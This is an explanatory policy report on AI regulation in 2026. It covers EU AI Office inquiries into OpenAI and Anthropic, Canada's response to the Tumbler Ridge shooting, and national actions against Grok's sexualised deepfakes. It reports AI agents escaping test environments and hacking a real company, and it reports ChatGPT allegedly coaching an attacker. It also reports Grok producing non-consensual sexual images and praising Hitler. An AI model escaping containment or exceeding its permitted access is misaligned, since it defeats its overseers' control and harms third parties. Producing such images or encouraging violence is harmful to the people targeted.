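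On 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers began, its senior officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Faisal dates the requests to 14 October, when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, discussed them in a speech in Dublin. But Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) had already described the Commission's demand for answers on 12 October.

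The European Commission asked how the companies secure their models, including whether they run them in environments the models cannot leave. It also asked about external evaluation and how the companies monitor use. On 9 October, the Commission convened its expert panel for a special meeting on loss of control and on whether people can still monitor advanced models.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies in November for more information about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A company could be fined for answering the first question incompletely, whatever the legal status of the tests.

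Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

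Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Lawyers discussing the case in October argued that the AI Office therefore has no authority over the July tests. Legislators wrote the exemption so that laboratories could experiment without treating each experiment as a product. A model its developer never releases may also have no "provider" under the Act, because a provider is someone who offers a model to others.

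According to Faisal, Commission officials think the exemption no longer protects the company once an agent leaves the laboratory and affects people in the EU, such as Hugging Face's users. Stanciuc reports a narrower argument, that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then be challenging the company's precautions, using the hacks as evidence that they were inadequate.

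Some of the Act's other provisions support the Commission's position. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which can happen before training ends. Under the Act's preamble, providers should also assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life. At least some duties therefore begin before release. A developer could reply that these early duties are meant to make a product safe by the time it goes on sale, and do not allow a regulator to supervise every test before then.

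The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. This definition describes planned trials, so it is a poor fit for an agent's accidental escape from a laboratory, even if the agent then hacks a real company.

Which model escaped may also matter. Faisal names the models in Anthropic's incidents as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model used for internal tests. The exemption applies only to activity before a model reaches the market, so Anthropic could invoke it most easily for the unreleased model, and less easily for a model that European customers could already use at the time of the test.

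Timing also complicates enforcement. The duties in Article 55 already applied in July, but the power to fine providers began in August, and European law restricts retroactive penalties. A risk assessment that was still inadequate in the autumn would be easier to punish than the escapes. This may be why the November questions covered what the companies had changed since the escapes.

If the companies' reading prevails, the AI Act would barely cover one of the more dangerous periods for a model, the time before release when developers use it internally, often with fewer restrictions than customers face. Other laws would still apply to a hack, but hacking offences usually require intent, and nobody at either company seems to have intended these intrusions. If the Commission's reading prevails, EU law would apply to a test in California that nobody in Europe knew about until it went wrong. The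 EU's courts would make the final decision if a company contested a fine.

### What the Commission has not used

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had publicly used only the first of its powers, the request for information. It had not announced a formal proceeding against a model provider, a compulsory evaluation, an order to change or withdraw a model, or a fine. It is still unknown whether a foreign developer would give the AI Office its source code or take a profitable model off the European market.

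The EU's enforcement of its Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms, suggests how long this might take. The duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened its first case that December, against the social network X, and fined X two years later, in December 2025. At the same pace, a case opened against an AI developer in December 2026 would lead to a fine at the end of 2028, when the model at issue would be long obsolete. Christoph argues that the early platform cases had an effect before any fines, because companies took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions.

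The AI Office also has a small staff for its task. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. The office has more than 30 companies to question, so the unit has little more than one person for each. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

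Pour Demain and others raised a related problem in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. The strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, including how much computing power they used and how their models performed in tests. The letter asks the EU to develop its own ways to check these claims and to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Without independent checks, a developer could understate the computing power it used in training and escape the systemic-risk duties. Employees can report this through the whistleblower channel that the AI Office opened in August, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel.

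How far the Commission goes will depend partly on politics, since the American government has threatened tariffs over the EU's digital rules.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus. The final version did not delay the duties of general-purpose model providers or the start of the Commission's powers over them. According to the Commission, it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Critics often cite the package as evidence that the EU is retreating.

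In the EU, the rules for developers of frontier models are in force, while an employer that uses AI to screen applicants has another year before the main duties for such systems apply. In most of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed, by contrast, duties fall mainly on deployers.

The AI Office also supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, along with systems integrated into very large platforms and search engines. One regulator can therefore now examine both ChatGPT and the model behind it, and trace a harmful answer from the product back to the model's training. These duties add to the workload of a small office. National authorities remain responsible for most other systems.

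The Omnibus also added to the Act a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, and developers may have to change the model itself to comply.

### When European rules spread abroad

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe how companies spread the EU's rules by following them everywhere, without any foreign government having to agree. Foreign legislators sometimes copy the rules later, often because their own exporters already comply and want local competitors to do the same.

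Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. The EU's market must be large enough that companies don't want to leave it. The EU must have the capacity to enforce its rules, and the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. They must also apply to something that cannot easily move, such as sales to European consumers, so that a company cannot escape them by relocating. Finally, keeping European and foreign production separate must be impractical or too expensive for the company.

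AI meets some of these conditions better than others. The EU market is large, no other jurisdiction surveyed has comparable binding duties for model developers, and a company cannot avoid the rules by moving its headquarters. The EU's capacity to enforce them is unproven. Most disagreement is about whether companies can separate what they do in Europe from what they do elsewhere.

Schwab and colleagues summarise a disagreement over whether the EU's AI rules will spread to other countries. Christoph argues that the EU's data-protection law spread because companies had to rebuild their systems for collecting and storing personal data, and had no reason to maintain a weaker set for other countries. An AI company, by Christoph's account, can sell the same model everywhere and give full risk assessments only to European customers. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because the rules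 may eventually require changes to the models themselves, though the EU would have to specify those rules early enough to influence how developers build the models. Iradukunda argues that the Code's safety measures already apply to models, and that signatories will use the European standard as their global baseline because customising a model for each market is expensive.

Let g be a company's extra cost of applying a European measure in the rest of the world, and d its cost of maintaining a separate arrangement for Europe. The company applies the measure everywhere if g is less than d. It leaves the European market if even the cheaper option costs more than that market is worth. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

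| Measure | Cost of extending it worldwide (g) | Cost of keeping it European (d) | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed report on training data | 5 | 0.1 | Europe only |
| Training a model to refuse help with weapons | 10 | 60 | Worldwide |
| Filter that screens users' questions | 20 | 2 | Europe only |
| Protecting the model's parameters from theft | 0 | 30 | Worldwide |

The third row weakens Iradukunda's argument, because a filter is separate from the model and a company can switch it on for some countries and off for others. The case for worldwide protection is therefore strongest for measures that alter the model's training or secure its parameters. A person in Kenya would benefit from those measures without any Kenyan law, but might not benefit from a European filter and would have no right to see a report sent only to Brussels.

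Strict rules can also lead a company to withhold products from Europe. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold from the EU a new version of its Llama model that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation. The dispute was mainly about data protection, but it shows that developers can separate markets by refusing to supply one.

### Have companies behaved differently?

There is good evidence that the Act has changed what developers tell regulators. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to its report that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act. OpenAI may have done so out of caution, without accepting that the Act covers its internal tests. But the notification gave a host jurisdiction formal notice of a serious failure, which none of the company's voluntary policies had promised. According to IAPP's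 *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, OpenAI also gave the Commission access to a new model before the August powers began. At the time, the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to its Mythos model.

OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework, which names both the EU's Code and the Californian law, is another sign. But some of the Code's main requirements came from frameworks that companies already had, so a document that resembles the Code may not reflect any change in what the company does.

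There is much less evidence about effects on the models themselves. The Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it, and that its dialogues with them aim to improve how they assess and reduce risks. It has not described any model that a provider delayed, retrained or withheld as a result. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, but earlier in the year Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, and in July both companies had accidents. Borak also reports incidents involving models from Meta, the one prominent company that has not signed, so comparing it with the signatories shows no clear difference.

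It is hard to credit the European Union with the safety measures that developers announced in autumn 2026. Outside assessors arrived at OpenAI and Anthropic after the AI Office gained its powers, but also after a summer of embarrassing accidents and public pressure in the United States. In November the Commission asked the companies directly what they had changed, so their replies should contain better evidence of the EU's influence.

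## What happened when OpenAI's rule decided whether Canadian police were told?

Canada had no equivalent of the EU's AI Act in June 2025, when OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in British Columbia over posts about gun violence. Staff then reviewed whether the account broke the company's usage policy and whether to alert the police. They banned the user but did not contact the police.

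On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge. According to Global News' *OpenAI reps summoned to Ottawa to discuss concerns following Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), the attacker killed their mother and half-brother, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school. The attacker then apparently died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. After the attacker's name became public, the company also discovered a second account that the attacker had used despite the ban.

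### The threshold and the law in 2025

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in a letter that the company did not alert police because reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" it required. A user's messages could therefore be alarming enough to lose them their account but still not meet the test for a police report. Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, says, however, that some OpenAI employees saw a potential for real violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police.

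No Canadian law required OpenAI to report to the police. Giansante contrasts this with banks, which must report suspected money laundering, and health professionals, who have duties when a patient seems dangerous. Internet services in Canada must also report child sexual abuse material, but they had no similar duty to report threats of violence.

Canadian law allowed some reports to police. The federal privacy statute lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. A company may also disclose information to a government body on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime someone is about to commit. It is debatable whether the posts met either condition, but OpenAI has cited its own threshold, not privacy law, as the reason it did not tell police.

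OpenAI wrote the rule for when to tell police, applied it and settled the disagreement among its staff. No Canadian official could have overruled the decision, because none knew about it, and this would be true even if the user had never harmed anyone.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter of 26 February set out looser criteria. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help to assess difficult cases, and OpenAI may see a risk of imminent violence even if the user has not discussed a target, a means and a time. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria the company "would refer the account" if it were discovered today. OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, local sources of help for users in distress, and better detection of banned users who return.

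It is unclear when the looser criteria took effect. O'Leary said the work with experts took place "several months ago", which could mean before the attack. Global News asked the company for the exact date and received no answer. If the new criteria were in force by January, OpenAI had a rule under which it would have reported this user, but had not applied it to accounts it had banned earlier.

In early March, Solomon tried to close that gap by asking Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to have every message flagged in the past year reassessed for referral to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Solomon said afterwards that OpenAI would do this. A company spokesperson described the other steps but did not specifically confirm the reassessment, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.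 Canada had no legal means of checking whether OpenAI followed through, and the company remains free to tighten its criteria again.

### Pressure from Ottawa

Solomon had summoned OpenAI's representatives to a meeting on 24 February, which the ministers for justice, public safety and culture also attended. The ministers expressed their "disappointment", and Solomon said that all options for regulating chatbots were on the table (Bronskill, 2026, *Ministers raise prospect of new AI safety regulations as shooting questions mount*). The justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would step in if OpenAI did not make changes. O'Leary's letter two days later credited the ministers with the idea of a direct police contact.

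The threat to legislate produced results faster than any statute could have, but those results were promises that only OpenAI could enforce. A government also cannot count on public anger over a massacre to give such a threat force.

The government also asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a public body that studies the risks of advanced AI, to examine OpenAI's practices. On 10 April, Solomon announced that the institute had access to all of the company's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The government does not appear to have published the report by early December.

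The minister had access to the protocols but did not know all the details of the case. In February, Solomon told reporters he was not seeking details of the posts from OpenAI, citing the criminal investigation. After the American magazine Mother Jones published an account of the conversations in September, Solomon said he had not known their extent, according to *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT interactions* (2026), a report by The Canadian Press.

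Media reports that month suggested ChatGPT had coached the attacker. If the reports are right, OpenAI's failure began with what its model told the user, and a duty to call the police would not have corrected that. Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, notes that Prime Minister Mark Carney promised parliamentary action in the autumn but did not make clear whether he meant a new law or a bill the government had already introduced.

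### An online harms law or a duty to report

On the day of the February meeting, Owen and Hayes (2026), two researchers at McGill University, sent ministers a memo titled *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. They recommended that the government revive an online safety bill that had lapsed before the 2025 election and add chatbots to it. Companies would have to assess the risks of their products, publish plans for reducing them, design their services with children in mind, and disclose their thresholds for alerting police. An independent regulator would enforce these duties.

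Owen and Hayes argue that chatbots carry many of the same risks as social media and are even less transparent, yet no Canadian regulatory framework covered them. They acknowledge that Ottawa was reluctant to burden American companies during a trade dispute, but they argue that a chatbot safety standard singles out American firms no more than Canada's standards for cars or medicines do.

With such a regulator, they say, the government would already have known how OpenAI flagged dangerous content and when it told the police. That is plausible for the company's general rules, but the regulator would not have learned about this particular user, and it might have found the 2025 threshold reasonable.

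Owen and Hayes nevertheless oppose starting with a duty to report. Such a duty would make companies monitor and disclose private conversations on a large scale, and it would help only once harm was close, whereas safer design might have prevented the danger. OpenAI worried about "over-enforcement", such as police turning up unannounced at a young person's door. The memo accepts that this concern has some merit but argues that a company should not weigh it alone.

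Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, makes the privacy objection at greater length in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. He separates rules about what a chatbot tells people from rules that make a company watch what people tell the chatbot. If the law required companies to report worrying chats, the same reasoning would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online. Low reporting standards could also expose innocent users to police investigations. Geist would instead make companies publish their standards for escalating a case and annual totals of their disclosures to the authorities. If the companies' standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones.

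In March, Geist (2026) also argued against bringing chatbots under the Online Harms Act, because a message to a chatbot is hard to distinguish from a search query or an email. The comparison describes what users do better than what the company does. An email provider delivers a message to someone else, whereas a chatbot answers it, and the answer can make matters worse. OpenAI was also already scanning conversations, and its staff read some of them. A reporting duty would mainly change what happened to its users after that review, but it could introduce the surveillance that Geist fears on services that do not scan.

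A reporting duty would also face a constitutional test. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which reviews the government's own bill against the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, says that a law authorising a search must not intrude on privacy more than is reasonably necessary. A court might treat a company that must search chats for the police as an arm of the state.

British Columbia's government wanted a reporting duty. Its premier, David Eby, called for one national reporting threshold to replace those that companies set themselves. Emily Laidlaw, who researches cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told paNOW that Canada could legislate, but that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable".

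### Missed threats and false reports

Laidlaw's point follows from how rare such attacks are. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users in a country and ten of them are planning serious violence. The figures below are invented, but any plausible figures would show a similar pattern.

| Reporting threshold | Planners reported | Other users reported | Chance that a report concerns a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
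| Strict | 2 of 10 | 100 | 1 in 51 |
| Middle | 5 of 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 201 |
| Loose | 8 of 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,251 |

The loose threshold identifies six more planners than the strict one, but it also results in police reports about 9,900 more people who were planning nothing, or 1,650 for each extra planner. If officers spent five hours on each report, handling the reports under the loose threshold would occupy about 30 of them full time. Some of the people reported would be novelists, and others would be teenagers in distress, whom a visit from armed police might make worse off.

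Better judgement can improve both columns, which is presumably why OpenAI brought in experts. But a company's reviewers have little information to work with. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out that even health professionals, who can consider a patient's history and access to weapons, struggle to assess threats. In the Tumbler Ridge case, police knew about the attacker's mental-health crises and about firearms in the home, while OpenAI had only the chats.

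This makes the company a poor judge of danger, but it is also a reason to report. An officer can make more sense of an ambiguous message by checking it against records of crises and guns, which might take minutes. The police could then sort many weak reports with little effort, provided that the law limited what they could keep about people who turned out to be of no concern.

The wording of a legal duty to report affects where companies set the threshold. CIGI warns that such a duty would encourage them to err on the side of caution. A company that is fined for each missed threat but not for false reports will choose something close to the loose threshold. A company with no duty has the opposite incentive, because reporting takes staff time and may reduce users' trust. Parliament could define the threshold itself and penalise careless reports. No threshold would apply to people who run an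 open-weight model on their own computers, where no company reviews the conversation.

### What Bill C-34 would change

The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It covers chatbots, as Owen and Hayes had wanted, and would create a regulator called the Digital Safety Commission. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) puts the maximum administrative penalty at C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, with higher criminal fines for the most serious offences.

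The bill as introduced, published by the Parliament of Canada, has three provisions that bear on a case like this one:

- Under section 51, a chatbot must interrupt the conversation if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available.
- Under section 53, the operator must reduce the risk that the chatbot will encourage such acts.
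- Under section 58, the operator must tell the commission what criteria it uses, "if any", to decide when to notify police, and how many notifications it has made.

None of them requires the operator to notify anyone. A company with no criteria could apparently comply with section 58 by stating that it has none. The public would see a company's criteria, unless the company could withhold them as confidential, but would not see the circumstances of individual reports. This is close to the transparency Geist proposed, although the law also regulates chatbots in a way he had opposed.

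Section 51 would also leave the company to make the hardest judgement, which is whether someone who describes a violent scenario has expressed an intention to carry it out. OpenAI's reviewers faced much the same uncertainty in 2025.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of the "clear national reporting threshold" the province had requested (Government of British Columbia, 2026). Fraser Valley Today reported that the culture minister, Marc Miller, told Sharma he wanted guidelines on reporting instead. Section 52 of the bill requires operators to follow any measures set by regulation for users who express an intention to kill or injure, so the government could arguably still require operators to call the police.

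MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left on the bill and would consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Much of the argument has been about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hate speech, neither of which would have affected OpenAI's decision.

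Even after the bill passes, the commission will have to be set up. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes an opposition member citing a government estimate that it would take 12 to 18 months, or more, before the regulator could be appointed and issue rules. Until then, OpenAI's threshold will still determine whether Canadian police are told about a user.

### The lawsuits and the question of prevention

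Victims and their families sued OpenAI in the United States, its home country. Seven suits were already before the federal court for Northern California when staff and students from the school announced 30 more in September (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation. The company filed dozens of motions asking the court to dismiss the claims (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

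British Columbia then sued too. *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California* (Mall, 2026) reported Sharma's announcement on 21 September. By suing in California, the province avoids having to enforce a Canadian judgment abroad, but it asks an American court to decide what the company owed to people in a Canadian town. In the 1976 Tarasoff case, a relevant precedent, California's supreme court held that therapists may have to take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient threatens. A chatbot company has no such professional relationship with its users, so a court might not extend the duty to it.

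Claimants who blame OpenAI for not alerting the police would also have to show that a report would have made a difference. Eby said in February that it "looks like" the company had the opportunity to prevent the killings. A report could have prevented them only if the police had taken it seriously, found grounds to act, and done something that still protected people more than seven months later. The attack happened even though the police already knew about the mental-health crises and the guns.

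A report might still have given police evidence they lacked. Canadian police can seek a warrant to seize firearms from someone whose possession of them endangers others, and evidence of violent thoughts could have strengthened an application. But OpenAI's reviewers had found no specific plan to pass on, and nobody can know how officers would have judged the posts in June 2025. O'Leary's statement that the company would now refer the account is based on the new criteria and doesn't show that a referral would have worked.

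A single case is also a poor guide to where the threshold should be. The public learned about this account because its user later killed people. OpenAI has presumably banned many others over violent posts, and most of those users probably never attacked anyone. To judge the 2025 threshold fairly, a regulator would need to know how many such accounts the company reviewed, how many it reported, and what happened afterwards in both the reported and unreported cases. Bill C-34 would require companies to provide the number of reports, but it does not expressly require them to provide the number of accounts they considered but did not report.

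## Can a country impose its own values on a model built elsewhere?

The values a model expresses depend on the text it is trained on, any further training, the instructions it receives in each conversation and the filters around it. A government that wants a foreign chatbot to respect local values has to influence at least one of these, and the easiest ones to influence have the most superficial effect.

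### How values enter a model

Developers usually first train a model on text that contains far more English than any other language. English made up about 90% of the training text for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The model picks up whatever attitudes are common in that text, without anyone choosing them individually.

In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples. People or other models compare possible answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they prefer. The raters' nationality may matter less than their instructions. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, including people from the Philippines and Bangladesh, but told them what to look for.

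System instructions are text that the developer, or a business using the model, places ahead of the user's message. A few words can have a large effect. In July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok soon began praising Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction. Filters are separate programs that check questions and answers and block some of them.

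| Where values enter | What it affects | Can it differ by country? |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Knowledge and default attitudes | Rarely, because a separate model is very expensive |
| Fine-tuning | Refusals, tone, handling of disputed topics | Yes, but the developer must test and maintain each version |
| System instructions | Language, local facts, topics to avoid | Easily |
| Filters | Particular questions, answers or images | Easily |

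A foreign government can fairly easily get a developer to block a topic or add a local warning, but changing the assumptions behind the model's other answers is much harder. An open-weight model gives a country more control because local engineers can fine-tune it themselves.

### Whose values models express

*Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared how five OpenAI models and people in 107 countries and territories answered ten questions from international surveys, on matters such as religion, trust in other people, abortion and homosexuality. By default, all five models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

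The researchers then told the models to answer as someone from a particular country. For the three newest models, this brought the answers closer to local opinion in 71% to 81% of the countries and territories. A one-sentence instruction can therefore localise a model's answers a good deal, but in the other 19% to 29% of places it didn't help or made the match worse. The newest model in the study was GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, so the figures may not hold for current models.

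In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked a range of models to describe nearly 4,000 political figures, instead of using survey questions, and then had each model judge whether its own description was favourable. Models from different regions differed in which figures they described favourably, and the same model could give different judgements in different languages. The study doesn't separate developers' deliberate choices from the influence of the training text.

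A government can't use either method to determine what a model *should* express. A survey average is not the same as a country's values, and a chatbot that repeated the average view of homosexuality in a conservative country would be a poor adviser to a gay teenager there. Someone still has to decide when a model should follow majority opinion.

### The Grok crisis of January 2026

The Grok crisis involved conduct that almost every legal system condemns. Grok is built into X, Musk's social network. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could upload a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress that person. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of 23,000 or more sexualised images of children, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample.

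Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok first and negotiated afterwards, while Britain and the European Union opened investigations and left the service running.

| | Legal basis | First major step in 2026 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Ministerial Regulation 5/2020 on private electronic services | Block on 10 January | Access restored on conditions |
| Malaysia | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, including section 233 | Block on 11 January | Access restored on 23 January |
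| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act 2023 | Investigation of X on 12 January | Open in October, with no provisional finding |
| European Union | Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Investigation of X on 26 January | Undecided in early December |

#### Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia's communications ministry described non-consensual sexual deepfakes as a serious violation of human rights and summoned X to explain itself. According to the national news agency ANTARA (2026), the regulation the ministry used gives the government broad authority to restrict platforms that fail to moderate "prohibited content".

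Malaysia gave the companies slightly more warning. Its regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards. In its replies, X relied mainly on users reporting bad images. TechNode Global (2026) reported that the regulator considered this inadequate because the danger came from the tool's design. The communications minister told Bernama (2026) that the restriction covered only Grok and left the rest of X available.

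Both governments restored access after X gave assurances. Malaysia did so after a meeting at which X confirmed that the required measures were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The regulator had also appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings, but The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk’s Grok chatbot* (2026) notes that the regulator did not specify what these would involve.

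Indonesia began restoring access to Grok at the start of February, about three weeks after blocking it. X had promised in a letter to strengthen its technical safeguards, restrict some features and tighten enforcement. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* quotes an official calling the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision". Indonesia was still relying on a developer's promise, but this one was backed by the ministry's credible threat to block Grok again if X broke it.

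#### What X changed, and where

X first limited the image feature to paying subscribers. The British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called this "insulting" (Michigan Public, 2026). On 14 January, X announced two further restrictions, quoted by DW. Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whoever asked. X would also block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

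The Record found the two measures hard to reconcile, since the second seems unnecessary if the first works. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* plausibly suggests that X stopped altering existing photographs everywhere but stopped creating new images of real people only where the law required it. If so, a woman in Kenya gained some protection because of a crisis in which her government played no visible part, but local law still determined whether someone could generate a new image of her in underwear.

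The restrictions also did not fully work. Euronews' *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reports that about a week later, the European non-profit AI Forensics found that Grok could still produce sexualised images of individuals. Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) and sometimes got such images even after telling it that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which covers the same test, reports that Grok's public account was no longer producing them in the large numbers it had before.

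Reuters published those results on 3 February, after Malaysia had lifted its block and Indonesia had begun lifting its own. The results don't prove that X misled either government, because X could have set stricter limits in those two countries than where the reporters were. But Malaysia relied on X's confirmation when it announced its decision, and did not mention any test of its own.

X's restrictions on Grok can't be attributed to any one government. The company announced them four days after Indonesia's block and two days after Britain opened its investigation, while authorities in the United States were also threatening action. The two blocks show that a middle-income country can act within days, but not that it could have changed Grok worldwide on its own.

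#### Why Britain and the EU are still investigating

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, started quickly. It contacted X on 5 January, demanded an explanation by 9 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It had to establish whether X had assessed the risk of illegal images, taken appropriate steps to keep people in Britain from seeing them, and removed them quickly (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom stressed that it is "not a censor" and does not tell platforms which posts to delete, and said that British law doesn't require a platform to restrict what people in other countries see.

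The Online Safety Act covers X better than it covers Grok. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's standalone service. Parliament wrote the Act to address the spread of harmful material, so it mainly covers content that users share with each other or find through a search. An image that a chatbot makes for one person is generally outside the Act's duties, although a service that publishes pornography must check users' ages.

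In February and March, Ofcom's researchers audited X and Grok on X using accounts the regulator controlled (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). By October, the evidence showed that accounts could view some pornography on X without proving their users were adults. X fixed this immediately. Ofcom then set aside the duties on protecting children from harmful content, without making findings on them, to concentrate on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It aimed to publish another update later in the year.

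If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It needs a court order to have X blocked. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety group, told a House of Lords committee that a court-led process does not allow "particularly speedy action". Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order companies to take interim steps in urgent cases. He accepted that this power would need limits and safeguards. It would bring Britain closer to Indonesia's approach.

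The EU's case concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Earlier in January, the Commission had ordered X to keep documents about Grok until the end of 2026 (Creatives Unite, *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X Over AI Chatbot's Role*, 2026).

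X has a weak defence on the published evidence. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok as a risk. One described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes from the technical and corporate links between Grok and X that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case, though X could argue that Grok is a separate service. The Commission had still not reached a decision more than ten months after opening the case.

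The EU's new ban on AI systems that generate such images, in force since 2 December, deals with the tool more directly. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers must build in adequate safeguards, such as detecting abuse, before they offer a system in the EU. The day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). Shortly before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but Vergnolle has reason to ask whether Europe needs more rules or more enforcement of existing ones.

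### Italy, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

At the end of March 2023, long before the Grok crisis, Italy's data-protection authority (the Garante) ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and did not check users' ages. In response, OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country.

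The Garante then listed what OpenAI had to do before ChatGPT could return to Italy. The company published fuller privacy notices, gave people in Europe a way to object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the order.

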